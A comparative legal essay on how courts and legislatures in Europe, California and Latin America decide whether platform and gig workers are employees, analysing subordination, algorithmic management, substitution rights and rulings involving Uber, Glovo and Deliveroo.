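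This is stricter than the German approach because control and personal service are both minimum requirements. If Rosa had a genuine, unrestricted right to send someone else to the depot, her claim to be an employee would fail even if the company controlled everything else. She probably would not be a limb (b) worker either, since that category also requires personal service. But courts can disregard a substitution clause that does not reflect the real agreement, as the Supreme Court did in *Autoclenz* (2011) with terms that let car cleaners send substitutes and refuse work.

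An employer can have control over a worker without supervising the work as it happens. In a 2024 tax case about part-time football referees, the Supreme Court held that there could be sufficient control even though nobody could overrule a referee during a match. Rosa could use that ruling to answer the objection that nobody tells her how to fix a brake.

California's ABC test works quite differently. The state's Supreme Court adopted it in 2018 and the legislature extended it the following year. It treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring company proves all three of these points:

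- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** she does work outside the usual course of the company's business;
- **C:** she customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

A company must prove all three points to win. Rosa's shop probably satisfies C, and her freedom at the bench might satisfy A. But a bicycle-rental company that employs mechanics will struggle to show that repairs lie outside its usual business, so Rosa would probably count as an employee because of B alone. B would not make an employee of a plumber who mended the depot's sink, because plumbing is outside that business.

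The drawback of this certainty is that B can also classify people who really do run their own businesses as employees, and the legislature wrote in a long series of exemptions. For exempt workers, including some business-to-business contractors, courts usually apply an older test that weighs several factors around the right to control. Voters approved separate rules for app-based drivers in 2020.

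### Four ideas of what subordination is

Rosa gets different answers partly because the tests rest on different ideas of subordination. The oldest idea is that an employee is someone who obeys orders. On this view Rosa is self-employed, since she decides when to come and how to do the repairs. The idea fits a foreman and a labourer well but works badly at both ends of the range of skills, because a surgeon knows more than the hospital manager and a leaflet distributor needs no instructions after the first morning. Loyens & Loeff likewise say of Dutch cases that simple work usually needs no instructions, so their absence does not show that the worker is self-employed.

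If subordination means integration into another's organisation, Rosa is subordinate. Her repairs keep the company's fleet running, and she does them in its depot alongside its staff. But this test can be circular. Waas reports German critics' objection that integration is often just another name for personal subordination. The Federal Labour Court has sometimes inferred integration from the power to give orders, in which case integration adds nothing to the inquiry. Some work, such as an errand for a single client, also involves no real organisation to be integrated into.

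A worker is economically dependent if they can't afford to lose the job. Rosa could afford to lose hers because she had a shop. If the shop closed, she would become dependent even though nothing at the depot had changed. That makes dependence an awkward basis for the employer's duties, since the company may not know about the shop and cannot control whether it survives. Lawyers have long recognized that subordination and economic dependence can exist without each other. A text published by the Direction générale du Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, describes subordination without dependence as only mildly troubling and dependence without subordination as the most troubling case.

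In 2020 the Cour de cassation refused to adopt economic dependence as the test, because the EU definition is based on subordination and France's Constitutional Council had used the same criterion the year before. Economic facts still matter as signs of self-employment, such as having one's own customers and setting one's own prices, as Mondaq's *Uber The Cour De Cassation Reclassify The Contractual Relationship* notes. Germany deals with dependence separately. Economically dependent people can be "employee-like", which gives them paid leave and the possibility of collective agreements but not general protection against dismissal. To qualify for collective agreements, a person must usually earn more than half their income from a single client, which Rosa doesn't.

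The newest idea is control by targets and data. Pritsch's *Trabalho plataformizado e o PLP nº152/2025* describes a "gamified" form of management in which drivers choose their hours while the company steers them with incentives, priorities and constant customer ratings. Rosa's depot works this way. The software never orders her to speed up, but she knows what happens to slow mechanics, so on this view she is subordinate.

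Scoring workers and acting on the scores cannot be enough to establish subordination. A supermarket also scores its suppliers on late deliveries and orders less from the bad ones, and nobody thinks a dairy company is the supermarket's employee. It seems more useful to ask what the worker can do about a bad score. The dairy can raise its price, buy another lorry or sell to a competitor. At the depot, Rosa can only work faster or make fewer mistakes, which is also all that an employee with a bad appraisal can do. Her shop makes it easier for her to leave, but it does not give her any more say over the depot.

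### Uncertainty, avoidance and adaptation

Rosa cannot be confident of the result in most of these countries. Critics consider this a serious defect because a company can gamble on a contractor label when the law is unclear. A Dutch government paper before the Eerste Kamer, the country's senate, identifies the lack of a clear and workable test as an important cause of false self-employment. Pritsch, a Brazilian labour judge, worries that very flexible factors would lead to even more litigation in his country. Courts may also treat an open list of factors as closed. *De smeltkroes van kwalificeren*, a Dutch article, cites a commentator who finds that lower courts often consider only the nine Deliveroo points.

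Fixed criteria are hard to agree on, though. An early draft of the German definition listed eight indicators, including whether the worker chose her hours, used someone else's equipment and guaranteed a result. The government soon withdrew the draft after fierce resistance. Most German commentators are disappointed with the text that parliament passed instead. Some object that it centres on instructions even though platform workers usually receive none.

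Companies can also redesign work so that it no longer meets the test for subordination. Uber lost in France in 2020 but won two cases there in July 2025, after changing its app. Ranc (2025), in *Uber (enfin) sous le seuil de la subordination*, notes that drivers could by then choose their route and reconnect almost at once after refusing three rides. He expects other platforms to copy the changes, and he notes that platforms had lobbied to weaken the law Uber was now complying with. The 2025 rulings are good evidence that redesigning the work can succeed, but weaker evidence that redrafting the contract is enough, since drivers also gained some real freedom. If an employer changes only the contract, courts applying the primacy of facts will still look at how the work is done.

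The main defence of these tests is that judges can apply them to forms of control that nobody foresaw. The French formula, which dates from 1996, does not mention a foreman, an office or a voice, so a court can count a location tracker as a way of checking work. According to Waas, some German authors see similar flexibility in the words "determined by others", which may cover a worker who receives no instructions but whose work someone else shapes in another way. *Platform work and the employment relationship*, by De Stefano, Durri and colleagues, reviews case law and legislation from many countries and finds Recommendation 198 a valuable guide for platform work. The ILO published that study of its own Recommendation, but the conclusion is sound because the Recommendation's list of indicators, which includes integration, availability and financial risk, does not depend on anyone giving an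 order aloud.

An adaptable test helps mainly workers who reach a court. Outside California and other places that put the burden of proof on the company, Rosa would normally have to bring the claim and prove the facts herself. Some of the most important facts, such as how a slow repair leads the software to give her fewer bicycles, are in the company's records.

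## European rulings on orders given by an app

In the first platform case to reach France's Cour de cassation, the company's tracking of its couriers helped one of them win. The food delivery company Take Eat Easy used an app that followed each courier's position in real time and added up the kilometres he rode. The company also gave out bonuses, and "strikes" for refusing a delivery or dropping out of a shift late. A courier with two strikes in a month lost his bonus. After three, the company summoned him to discuss his motivation, and after four it closed his account.

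The Paris appeal court rejected the courier's claim, partly because he chose his own time slots each week, according to JD Supra's *Recharacterization of the relationship*. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in *Arrêt n°1737 du 28 novembre 2018* (2018), holding that real-time tracking and a power to punish amounted to a power to direct and check the work, so the appeal court could not deny subordination after finding those facts.

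The court said little about workers' freedom to choose their slots. Platforms have relied on that freedom ever since, and later rulings differ mainly in how judges treat it.

### Free to log off

In 2020, France's Cour de cassation rejected Uber's argument that its drivers could not be under anyone's orders because they chose when and for how long to connect. The court said that a driver who connects joins a service that Uber has organised, as the law firm Soulier Avocats' *Uber les chauffeurs sont des salariés selon la Cour de cassation* explains. On this reasoning, a driver is subordinate while he is connected, however he spends the rest of his week.

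The Uber driver had no customers of his own and no say over fares, according to WageIndicator's *March 2020* (2020). Uber imposed the route, adjusted his fare if he left it, and did not show him the destination in advance. The judges treated these facts as direction and control, and the penalties for refusing work as sanctions. The Cour de cassation noted that Uber could disconnect a driver temporarily after three refusals, and that he could lose his account if he cancelled too often or passengers reported "problematic behaviours".

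Britain's Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Uber v Aslam*, in February 2021. Uber set the fares and contract terms, hid the destination until pick-up, and limited contact between drivers and passengers. Drivers who refused too many trips got warnings, and then the app logged them off for ten minutes. Those whose average rating stayed below 4.4 out of 5 could lose their accounts. The court accepted that drivers could choose when and how much to work, but many casual workers can also turn down shifts and still work for someone else during the shifts they take. The court held that the drivers were limb (b) workers, the British category between employee and contractor, whenever they were logged in within their licensed area and willing to take trips. It acknowledged that waiting time might be harder to count if a driver was also waiting for jobs from a rival.

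Workers' freedom to choose their hours can also be smaller than it looks. Glovo, a Spanish delivery platform, let riders reserve their own time slots, but riders with higher scores chose first. The score depended on customers' ratings, recent efficiency and work at busy times, and a rider who missed a reserved slot without a good reason lost 0.3 points out of 5. A rider who chose to stay at home could therefore find only quiet hours left the following week.

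In September 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a Glovo rider was an employee, unanimously reversing a Madrid court's decision against him (Todolí Signes, *Comentario a la Sentencia que considera a los Riders empleados laborales*, 2020). The court found that he did not organise the work himself, negotiate with the restaurants or receive his pay from the customers (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia 805/2020*, 2020). He had signed a contract as an "economically dependent" self-employed worker, a Spanish category for people who earn at least three quarters of their income from one client, but the court held that he did not meet the conditions for it.

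In January 2020, Italy's Court of Cassation held that Foodora's riders in Turin were free to decide whether to work, but that Foodora organised the work once they had agreed to do it. This was hetero-organisation, so employment rules applied to the riders without a finding that they were employees. Riders told Foodora which shifts they could work, and the company then assigned the shifts. At the start of a shift, they had to be in one of three areas, log in and turn on location tracking. The app gave them the restaurant's address, they confirmed each step on their phones, and they faced a €15 penalty if a delivery took more than thirty minutes. In November 2020, a Palermo court went further and found that a Glovo rider was an employee.

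The Italian distinction seems the clearest answer to the argument about logging off. The tests for subordination mainly concern how the work proceeds once it has begun, whereas the freedom to log off concerns whether a working relationship begins on a given day. That freedom can still be real and valued. A student who rides only during term has a flexibility that a waiter on a fixed rota does not.

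If a courier is an employee for three hours on Friday and owes the company nothing on Saturday, it is unclear whether the courier has one lasting job or hundreds of very short ones. The difference matters because protection against dismissal is worth very little in a job that ends each time the worker closes the app. The German Federal Labour Court faced this problem in a case where the worker did not even reserve shifts.

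### The German photo errands

The company in case 9 AZR 102/20 checked how shops and petrol stations displayed its customers' branded products. It split this work into small errands and offered them through an online platform to registered users, often called crowdworkers. A typical errand was to photograph a display in a shop and answer set questions about it.

Users signed a basic agreement that did not oblige them to accept errands or the company to offer them. Each accepted errand came with precise instructions and normally a two-hour limit. Users earned experience points for completed errands, and enough points raised their level, which determined how many errands they could hold at once.

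The number of errands a user could hold at once mattered because the errands were small and the shops were some distance apart. A user limited to one errand might drive twenty minutes for a few euros and then have to look for another, while a user with ten could plan a round through neighbouring towns and earn much more per hour. Because points raised this limit, they were worth money even though the company paid no bonus for them, and users could get them only by doing more errands.

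The claimant completed 2,978 errands in eleven months, an average of about nine a day. He earned roughly €1,750 a month for around twenty hours a week. In February 2018 the company told him that it would offer him no more work, to avoid future disagreements. He went to court to establish that he had a permanent job.

Two courts in Munich rejected the worker's claim. The regional labour court reasoned that an employment contract requires a duty to work, and that the basic agreement contained none. In the court's view, neither his working almost every day nor his reliance on the money changed this.

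On 1 December 2020 the Federal Labour Court disagreed. It accepted that the claimant had no contractual duty to take errands and that the basic agreement alone was not an employment contract. But under German law, whether someone is an employee depends on how the parties carry out their relationship, and practical pressure can direct a person's work as effectively as an instruction. A client can organise the work so that people do what it wants without being told.

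The court applied this to the platform and found that the claimant was an employee. The errands were simple and the company prescribed them step by step, so he had almost no choice about how to do them. He had to do them himself through a personal account. The level system made the work pay properly only for people who kept accepting bundles of errands, which induced him to carry out checks continuously in the area where he lived. Together, these facts meant that he worked under instructions, that others determined his work and that he was personally dependent.

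The incentive scheme put pressure on the claimant to accept errands, although the Munich court had found that he had no duty to do so. He could refuse any single errand, but refusing many would have kept him from the level at which the work was worthwhile. This also explains why the Federal Labour Court could find a single continuing relationship instead of 2,978 separate contracts.

He gained rather little from winning. In June 2019, while the case was under way, the company had given him notice in case an employment relationship existed, and the court held that this notice was valid. He also could not simply claim his old monthly earnings for the time after the company stopped offering him work, because a fee agreed with a contractor is not necessarily the wage the parties would have agreed for an employee. The usual pay for such work applied instead, and the court sent that part of the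 case back to the court in Munich.

One objection is that rewards are not orders. A coffee shop's loyalty card and a wholesaler's better terms for regular customers encourage repeat business without directing anyone's work. An independent photographer who takes many jobs from one agency also tends to get better ones. If every scheme that rewards repeated work counted as direction, very few workers would still be classed as contractors.

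The court relied on the level system only in combination with detailed instructions and simple, personal work. A photographer with a loyal client still decides how to light the picture and can usually negotiate the fee, whereas the claimant could only photograph the shelf as instructed or leave the errand to someone else. The objection is stronger against the court's treatment of an incentive as a substitute for a duty to work, since the claimant could have stopped on any day without breaking a promise.

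Under this reasoning, someone who used the same app for ten errands a year would probably not be an employee, because the incentives never led him into continuous work. Users with identical terms can therefore have different employment statuses. A company might avoid a finding of employment by letting every user combine errands from the first day. The instructions would stay as detailed, but users would feel much less pressure to keep accepting work.

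### Employees without a duty to accept in Portugal

Portugal's Supreme Court went further than the German court by finding employment even where refusing work had no consequences. Its Glovo ruling of 29 October 2025 is a good test of the argument about freedom because the parties agreed on the facts, and many of those facts favoured the company.

The Supremo Tribunal de Justiça's *Processo nº 30191/23.6T8LSB.L1.S1* (2025) concerns a courier whom labour inspectors had found working outside a Lisbon shopping centre. He chose his hours and his route, and could stay offline for months without losing his account. He could refuse any delivery, or cancel one he had accepted, without affecting later offers or prices. He could subcontract the work or ride for competitors, and he had declared income from another source. He could also change a "multiplier" in the app once a day to raise his pay a little.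 Two lower courts decided he was not an employee.

Portugal's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts' rulings in a Glovo courier's case. Under the country's statutory presumption, once the courier had shown certain signs of employment, Glovo had to prove that he worked with real autonomy, and it failed. The judges relied on the location tracking that the app required while he waited for orders, Glovo's control of pay, and its right to close an account for any reason or none.

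They also quoted a ruling from two weeks earlier that explained why a courier can refuse deliveries and log in when he likes. The business has many couriers competing with one another, so if one declines a delivery, another will take it, and the company doesn't need to make any particular person work. Riding for several platforms proves little either, because Portuguese law allows people to have two jobs. The courier does not reach the market independently, since his work makes sense only as part of the platform's service.

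This is a persuasive explanation of why a platform can be so relaxed about attendance. But it fits oddly with the idea of subordination, because it describes how a company gets its work done without commanding any individual. A shopping centre also relies on having enough customers without controlling when each one arrives. The couriers become a workforce through the rest of the arrangement, in which the company sets most of their pay, locates them and can exclude them at will.

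Two findings in the judgment are less careful. The judges cited customer ratings as evidence that Glovo evaluated couriers, although under the agreed facts only the courier saw his ratings and Glovo did not use them to judge his work. They also counted the equipment condition as met, even though he supplied his own vehicle, phone and bag. The result probably does not depend on either point, since the presumption requires only some of the six listed signs and the judges found five.

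On the same day, the same court ruled in a similar case against Uber Eats that the courier was also an employee. According to the text of the ruling on jurisprudencia.pt, the app did not offer him deliveries unless his GPS was on, and Uber Eats set the price whether or not he accepted it. The Supreme Court had already decided for a Glovo courier in May 2025, according to *Portugal Supreme Court Glovo courier recognised as employee* (2025), an entry in the platform case database of Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions.

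Later Portuguese rulings have been less uniform. In *Processo nº 4250/23.3T8VFX. L2. S1* (2026), decided in January, the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça considered a courier who had joined Uber Eats through a "fleet partner", a company that received his pay from the platform and kept a share. The court annulled an appeal ruling in Uber Eats' favour but did not declare the courier an employee. It sent the case back for more facts about the agreements among the three parties and the tools that let couriers influence their pay. Two weeks later, according to Pérez-Llorca's *Employment Flash News* (2026), the Lisbon appeal court overturned a judgment that had recognised another Uber Eats courier as an employee.

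### Rulings for the platforms

French judges had meanwhile begun to ask for more precise proof. In April 2022 the Cour de cassation quashed a Paris appeal court's finding that a driver for Le Cab, a ride-hailing service, had an employment contract. The driver had signed two contracts with Le Cab's operator, Voxtur, one for long-term car rental and one to join its computer system (Cour de cassation, 2022). The Cour de cassation overturned the finding because the appeal judges had not established that Voxtur held the powers to direct, check and punish.

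Nine months later the court annulled a Lyon ruling in Uber's favour because the judges had misapplied the legal test, according to Eurofound's *French Cour de Cassation*. Appeal courts could err in favour of either companies or workers if they did not connect the facts to the three powers, so the law had not simply moved towards the companies.

Uber won two cases in France's highest court in July 2025, after changing its app. Eurofound's *France highest court rules that Uber drivers are independent contractors* (2025) describes one of them, in which the court used the same definition of subordination as before and upheld a Paris judgment from January 2024. Despite the paper's title, the decision concerned one driver's relationship with Uber. Ranc notes that the court did not publish the rulings in its official bulletin, which suggests that it regarded them as applications of existing law.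 They do not overrule the 2020 judgment, and a driver who worked under the older version of the app could still rely on that judgment.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's drivers were employees and described algorithmic management as a "modern relationship of authority". Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber* (2021) lists the union's arguments, which included Uber's rating system and its control over fares and disputes.

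Uber appealed, and six drivers joined the case on its side. In February 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in this case that a worker's outside business activity counts in deciding whether they are an employee. GGI, an international network of professional firms, adds that this activity must be genuine and that judges should consider how much the driver depends on one or more clients.

On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that the six drivers were self-employed. They had invested in their own cars, chose their hours, could refuse rides and bore financial risk, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026). The court also considered that many drivers work through several platforms at once. An Uber spokesperson called the decision a victory for thousands of drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026).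 But the judges stressed that status depends on each driver's circumstances and that others might still be employees, a point reflected in the title of DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026).

The first Dutch court concentrated on what Uber's software did to drivers, while the appeal court gave much more attention to the drivers themselves. Under the appeal court's approach, Uber would have to know a good deal about each driver's finances to know what it owed him.

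### The right to send someone else

In an April 2020 order, the EU's Court of Justice considered together several freedoms of a courier, B, who delivered for the British parcel company Yodel. B recorded deliveries on a handheld device from Yodel but used his own vehicle and phone. He could deliver parcels in any order between 7.30 am and 9 pm, set a maximum number of parcels, and use a substitute, though Yodel could reject one who lacked suitable skills. He was also free to work for competitors but worked only for Yodel.

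The court held that someone with all this freedom is not a worker under the EU's working-time rules, provided that the independence is not fictitious and there is no relationship of subordination. It left the British employment tribunal to decide whether those conditions were met. They narrow the ruling considerably, because a court that finds subordination can disregard the list of freedoms. Five months later, the Spanish Supreme Court saw no need to refer Glovo's case to the EU court (Tribunal Supremo, 2020).

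The right to send a substitute carried more weight in Britain's Deliveroo case. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain wanted the company to bargain with it over riders in the Camden and Kentish Town area of London. The union relied on the right to form and join trade unions in Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In November 2023 the Supreme Court decided that the riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of Article 11. It used the indicators in ILO Recommendation 198 and found that the most important fact was the riders' almost unlimited right to have someone else make their deliveries.

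A rider could have someone else make a delivery without Deliveroo's approval, before or after accepting the order. Few riders used this right, and Deliveroo had put it into new contracts shortly before the original hearing, but the body that heard the evidence found the right genuine. Deliveroo did not object when a rider passed on jobs and kept part of the fee, and it did not punish riders for refusing orders or working for rivals.

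Whether a worker can send a substitute matters to employment status because an employer hires a particular person and expects that person to do the work. A company that does not care who turns up seems to be buying a delivery rather than somebody's labour. A worker who can send others and keep a margin is also starting to run a business.

A delivery app can make it unimportant who does the work without giving workers much independence, because it shows the same instructions, map and price to whoever holds the phone. A company can therefore offer workers the right to send a substitute without giving up much. Dutch courts give this right little weight when the pay is too low for a worker to hire anyone, which seems better than asking only whether the right exists.

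Other courts have given less weight to a courier's right to send a substitute. The Portuguese Glovo courier could subcontract and was still an employee. In the Uber Eats case, the courier could name a substitute only before accepting an order and only from people with their own active accounts on the platform, and Uber Eats still paid the original courier. Dutch courts found that Deliveroo's riders were employees even though they too could send replacements. The British and Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about Deliveroo couriers, but they applied different rules to somewhat different facts.

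### Which facts decided the cases

Penalties for refusing work were the most useful evidence for workers. Judges could treat Take Eat Easy's strikes, Uber's temporary disconnections and Glovo's lost points as sanctions, even without a disciplinary hearing or a written warning. The penalties also weakened the argument that workers were free, because they made it harder to refuse work. Companies that removed or softened them, as Uber did in France, had a much better chance of winning, although the German and Portuguese rulings show that doing so is not always enough.

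Courts discuss price-setting in nearly every judgment, but it seldom decides a case alone. A company that sets the fee stops the worker from competing on price, one of the main things a business does. But many small businesses also accept a large customer's prices, and the Dutch drivers were self-employed even though Uber largely determined the fares. Tools such as Glovo's multiplier make a company's control over price harder to judge, because a courier who raises his rate may lose the order to someone who has not. A court would need data on offers and earnings to know how much choice the tool gives him.

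Whether a rating is evidence of control depends on how the company uses it. In Spain the score determined who got the best hours, and in Britain a low average could end a driver's work. These uses supported the judges' findings of control. Ratings that only the worker sees are closer to customer comments. The Portuguese Glovo ruling would have been more convincing if the court had kept to this distinction.

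Judges also disagreed about which equipment mattered. The Tribunal Supremo found the digital platform far more important economically than the rider's own equipment. The Portuguese judges likewise treated the app as the main tool in the operation. According to Eurofound's *Platform Work Directive*, a lower court in the Basque Country later ruled on 168 Glovo couriers and called the app a work instrument that covertly manages and supervises them. The Amsterdam judges, however, treated the drivers' cars as a business investment.

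Part of this difference comes from the price of the equipment, since a taxi costs far more than a bicycle and exposes its owner to a larger loss. Price doesn't explain all of it, because British Uber drivers also supplied their own cars. The Spanish comparison is about who owns what makes the service possible, while the Dutch one is about what the worker has put at risk. Both are reasonable, but the first will nearly always favour employment on a platform, because no courier could build an app that competes with Glovo's.

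### Why similar apps got different results

The simplest explanation for the differing rulings is that some of the apps were different. The driver in the 2020 French Uber case had worked in 2016 and 2017, and the version of the app that the court considered in 2025 gave drivers more control. Judges often rule on how an app worked several years earlier, and a company can change its software many times before the judgment. A ruling against an app is therefore a less reliable guide to its next version than a ruling against a factory would be to the same factory a year later.

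Claimants also sought different things, so counting these rulings as wins and losses on a single question would make European judges look more divided than they are. The British Uber drivers wanted the minimum wage and holiday pay, which required only the intermediate status of "worker". The Deliveroo case concerned trade union rights, and the order in Yodel concerned working time. Foodora's riders received employment protections without being classified as employees.

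High courts mostly review questions of law and accept the facts that earlier judges found. The British Supreme Court could not investigate for itself how often Deliveroo's riders sent substitutes, and the Portuguese court sent the fleet-partner case back because the earlier judges had established too few facts. If a lawyer does not prove at the first hearing that refusals lead to fewer offers, it is very hard to do so later.

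The burden of proof can decide a close case. Glovo lost in Portugal partly because it had to prove the courier's autonomy. In the Dutch case, the appeal court found that the available information did not establish that Uber's drivers had employment contracts, according to the law firm act legal's *Uber drivers are not automatically employees*. The union's claim concerned drivers in general, and the evidence about individual businesses made a general answer difficult. Portuguese prosecutors had asked the courts about particular couriers, such as the four in the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça's *Revista n.º 1980/23.3T8CTB.C2.S1*.

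Even allowing for all this, the courts still disagree to some extent. Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri (2026), in *The EU Platform Work Directive*, point to the French and Dutch decisions and ask whether courts are turning towards the platforms. The Portuguese rulings of the same period make a general turn unlikely. The courts seem to differ on whose situation they examine. The Portuguese judges looked at how the company gets its deliveries done, and found that it could firmly control the service while leaving each courier free. The Dutch judges looked at the individual driver and found someone who had used that freedom to build a business.

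## Latin American rulings and statutes on orders given by an app

Brazil's labour code has provided since 2011 that software can give orders, which European judges had to infer. That was about three years before Uber started operating in Brazil, yet Brazilian judges still disagree about whether platform workers are employees. Four other Latin American countries have passed statutes on platform work since 2022, but these do not fully settle who counts as an employee, partly because three of them rely on the parties' agreement or on the old tests.

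### Command by computer in Brazil's labour code

Article 2 of Brazil's labour code (CLT) defines an employer as a business that takes on the risks of its activity, hires and pays workers, and directs their personal services. Article 3 defines an employee as a natural person who works for an employer more than occasionally, in a dependent position and for a wage. Brazilian courts read the two articles together and treat a worker as an employee only if the worker is a person rather than a company, does the work personally and more than occasionally, is paid, and is subordinate.

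Article 6 concerns the place of work. In 2011 Congress extended it to all remote work and added that, for the purposes of legal subordination, command, control and supervision by computer, including over a telecommunications network, are equivalent to those exercised personally and directly. The amendment suited teleworkers. An insurance clerk who processes claims at home is no less subordinate because her manager follows her progress on a screen rather than in person.

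Under the rule, a platform can no longer argue that a courier received no commands because no person spoke to him. The courier still has to show that the app's messages amount to commands. A weather warning is only information, and so is a suggested route that he can ignore without penalty. If the company cuts his fee when he leaves the route, the suggestion starts to look like an order. He also has to meet the remaining conditions, including that he works more than occasionally.

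### A divided labour court

Panels of Brazil's Superior Labour Court, the country's highest court for employment disputes, have disagreed about whether Uber drivers are employees. In February 2020 the Fifth Panel held that a driver was self-employed. It relied on his freedom to go offline whenever he liked and on his 75% to 80% share of the fare, which it considered more typical of a partner than of an employee. The Fourth Panel also sided with Uber. In April 2022 the Third Panel found that a driver was an employee, and the Eighth Panel did the same that December.

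The driver's share of the fare is weaker evidence than it looks, because he pays for the car. Suppose a passenger pays 100 reais, of which the driver keeps 75 and Uber keeps 25. If the driver spends 40 on fuel, rental and repairs, he has 35 left for his work, while Uber pays none of those costs. His share does show that he bears commercial risk, which article 2 assigns to the employer. But a court can take that to mean either that he is running a business or that the company has shifted its own risk onto him.

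The Third Panel's ruling emphasized algorithmic subordination, the idea that control by targets and data is a form of command even if nobody gives individual orders. Supporters regard article 6 as the statutory basis for this idea. The panel also found subordination in the traditional sense, so its decision did not rest on the new idea alone.

Article 6 treats the computer as the means of command, so the employer is the company that uses it, just as a factory worker is employed by the company and not by its time clock. Some labour judges have objected that nobody has an employment relationship with a mathematical formula, which is true but does not answer this point. A better objection is that judges can use the phrase "algorithmic subordination" in place of evidence, since scoring people by software does not by itself make them employees. A judge who finds algorithmic subordination should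 therefore be able to point to what the software did to the driver when he refused a trip or let his rating fall.

### The Supreme Court steps in

Platforms that lost in the labour courts used constitutional complaints to reach the Supreme Court faster than they could through an ordinary appeal. In such a complaint, a party claims that a lower court has disobeyed one of the Supreme Court's binding decisions. The platforms relied mainly on rulings that allowed companies to outsource their core activities and upheld a statute on self-employed road hauliers.

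In November 2023 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court suspended a case that the delivery company Rappi had lost in a regional labour court. According to the news outlet Brasil de Fato, he wrote that the regional court seemed to disregard the Supreme Court's acceptance of contracts other than traditional employment. The following month the Supreme Court's First Panel held that drivers have no employment relationship with platforms. According to J1 Diário, the full court had taken the same view in rulings that applied only to individual cases.

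Critics object to the Supreme Court's procedure as well as its results. A lawyer interviewed by Brasil de Fato argued that whether couriers are employees is a factual question under the labour code, which would not normally reach the Supreme Court. In a law thesis on these complaints, Reis (2024) found that the court did not decide them uniformly and sometimes confused whether a worker is an employee with whether the labour courts have jurisdiction. Reis also examined whether the court was stretching its precedents, improperly reviewing evidence and weakening the primacy of facts.

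The outsourcing precedent seems a poor fit. When a car factory outsources its paint shop, the contractor employs the painters. The Supreme Court allowed the factory to choose who employs them. A Rappi courier who is not Rappi's employee generally has no employer. Moraes is right on the broader point that the constitution does not require every contract for work to be an employment contract, but that does not determine which kind of contract a particular courier has.

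### Theme 1291

In February 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court agreed to settle the matter for the whole country, as Theme 1291, in Uber's appeal against a ruling for a driver. All six justices who had voted by 28 February considered the question constitutional and gave it "general repercussion", according to Brasil de Fato. Every Brazilian court will therefore have to follow the Supreme Court's answer. The next week Uber asked the court to suspend similar cases nationwide, which numbered about 17,000 at the time, according to Itabira Online.

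The Supreme Court is due to decide Uber's appeal together with a complaint by Rappi. *STF adia retomada do julgamento sobre uberização* (Richter, 2026) summarises the arguments. Rappi maintains that the labour courts defied the Supreme Court's earlier decisions. Uber says it is a technology company, not a transport company, and argues that treating drivers as employees would change the purpose of its business and so violate the constitutional principle of free enterprise. The prosecutor-general also opposes recognising an employment relationship.

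If the court accepted Uber's constitutional argument without limits, the argument would also count against minimum wages and paid holidays, which restrict how every employer does business. The first article of Brazil's constitution also names the social values of work alongside free enterprise. A narrower version of the argument is that a labour court interferes with a lawful business if it forces employment on drivers who really are independent. But the court would still have to decide whether they are independent from the facts about the app.

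The justices heard oral arguments on 1 October 2025 and then suspended the case (Richter, 2026, *Supremo retoma julgamento sobre uberização*). Two weeks later, Silva (2025) reported in *STF busca saída para a uberização com garantias, mas longe da CLT* that the court's president, Edson Fachin, was seeking a consensus to improve workers' conditions without recognising them as employees. That would come close to creating a new category by judicial decision, and would spare the justices from choosing between full employment rights and almost none, the only options the parties have put to them.

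The case returned to the court's agenda on 24 June 2026, when no justice had given an opinion on the merits, according to *STF pauta ações para definir futuro dos trabalhadores por aplicativo* (Alfaia, 2026). Fachin postponed it because the ILO had just adopted its Convention on platform work. *Lula envia ao Congresso convenção que adiou julgamento no STF sobre trabalho* (Macia, 2026) reports that he treated the Convention as a new fact that might affect the outcome and gave the parties five days to comment. The first votes were then due on 27 August, but that day the court gave priority to a case about internet users' data and set no new date.

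The case was still undecided on 9 November, when the government sent the Convention to Congress. Lemos and Carvalho (2026) report in *Governo envia ao Congresso proposta de ratificação da Convenção 193 da OIT* that approval requires 60% of the votes in the legislative houses, the share a human-rights treaty needs to rank as a constitutional amendment in Brazil. That rank would matter because Uber's argument is constitutional. But ratification would not decide the case because, as Macia points out, the Convention gives no specific instruction on how to classify these workers.

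Brazil's Congress has not settled the question by statute, although Meira and Mantilla-León (2026), in *Rights and regulation of platform work in Latin America*, count nearly 35 bills between 2020 and January 2026. The government's 2024 bill, which followed talks with companies and workers' representatives, proposed minimum earnings, collective bargaining and company social security contributions for ride-hailing drivers. It left out couriers because the negotiators could not agree about subordination in delivery work. Ghirotto and Bandeira (2026), in *Deputados eleitos chegam à Câmara com propostas para regular trabalho por aplicativos*, expect the subject to regain momentum in 2027, after newly elected deputies take their seats.

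### Uruguay and Chile: rulings first, then statutes

A labour court in Montevideo, Uruguay, held in 2019 that an Uber driver was an employee. An appeal court upheld the decision in June 2020, drawing on the signs of employment in ILO Recommendation 198. Meira and Mantilla-León describe Uruguay's case law before its statute on platform work as consistently in favour of an employment relationship.

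Uruguay's Law 20,396, passed in February 2025, gives minimum protection to all workers in delivery and urban passenger transport, whether employed or self-employed. Companies must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or affect decisions about their work. When such a decision has a significant effect, the worker can ask for an explanation and speak to a designated contact person. The law also gives workers a right over their "digital reputation". Their ratings belong to them, and they have access to them for up to a year after leaving. This right is much more useful if rival platforms accept the ratings, because workers can then change companies without having to rebuild their reputation.

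The law is vaguer on employment status. It allows the relationship to be either employment or self-employment, depending on its characteristics, but gives no substantive test for telling them apart. Meira and Mantilla-León criticise it for leaving so much to the parties' agreement, since the company writes the terms and the courier can only accept them. Uruguayan courts could still look at how the work is done, as they did in 2020, but a company that loses such a case can now point out that the legislature expressly accepted self-employment on platforms.

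In Chile, the Concepción Court of Appeals ruled in January 2021 in favour of a courier, Arredondo, against the delivery company PedidosYa. The labour ministry held that courts should determine employment status case by case, and litigation increased as a result. Law 21,431, passed in 2022, was the first statute in Latin America specifically about platform work. It divides platform workers into dependent and independent, using the labour code's existing test of subordination.

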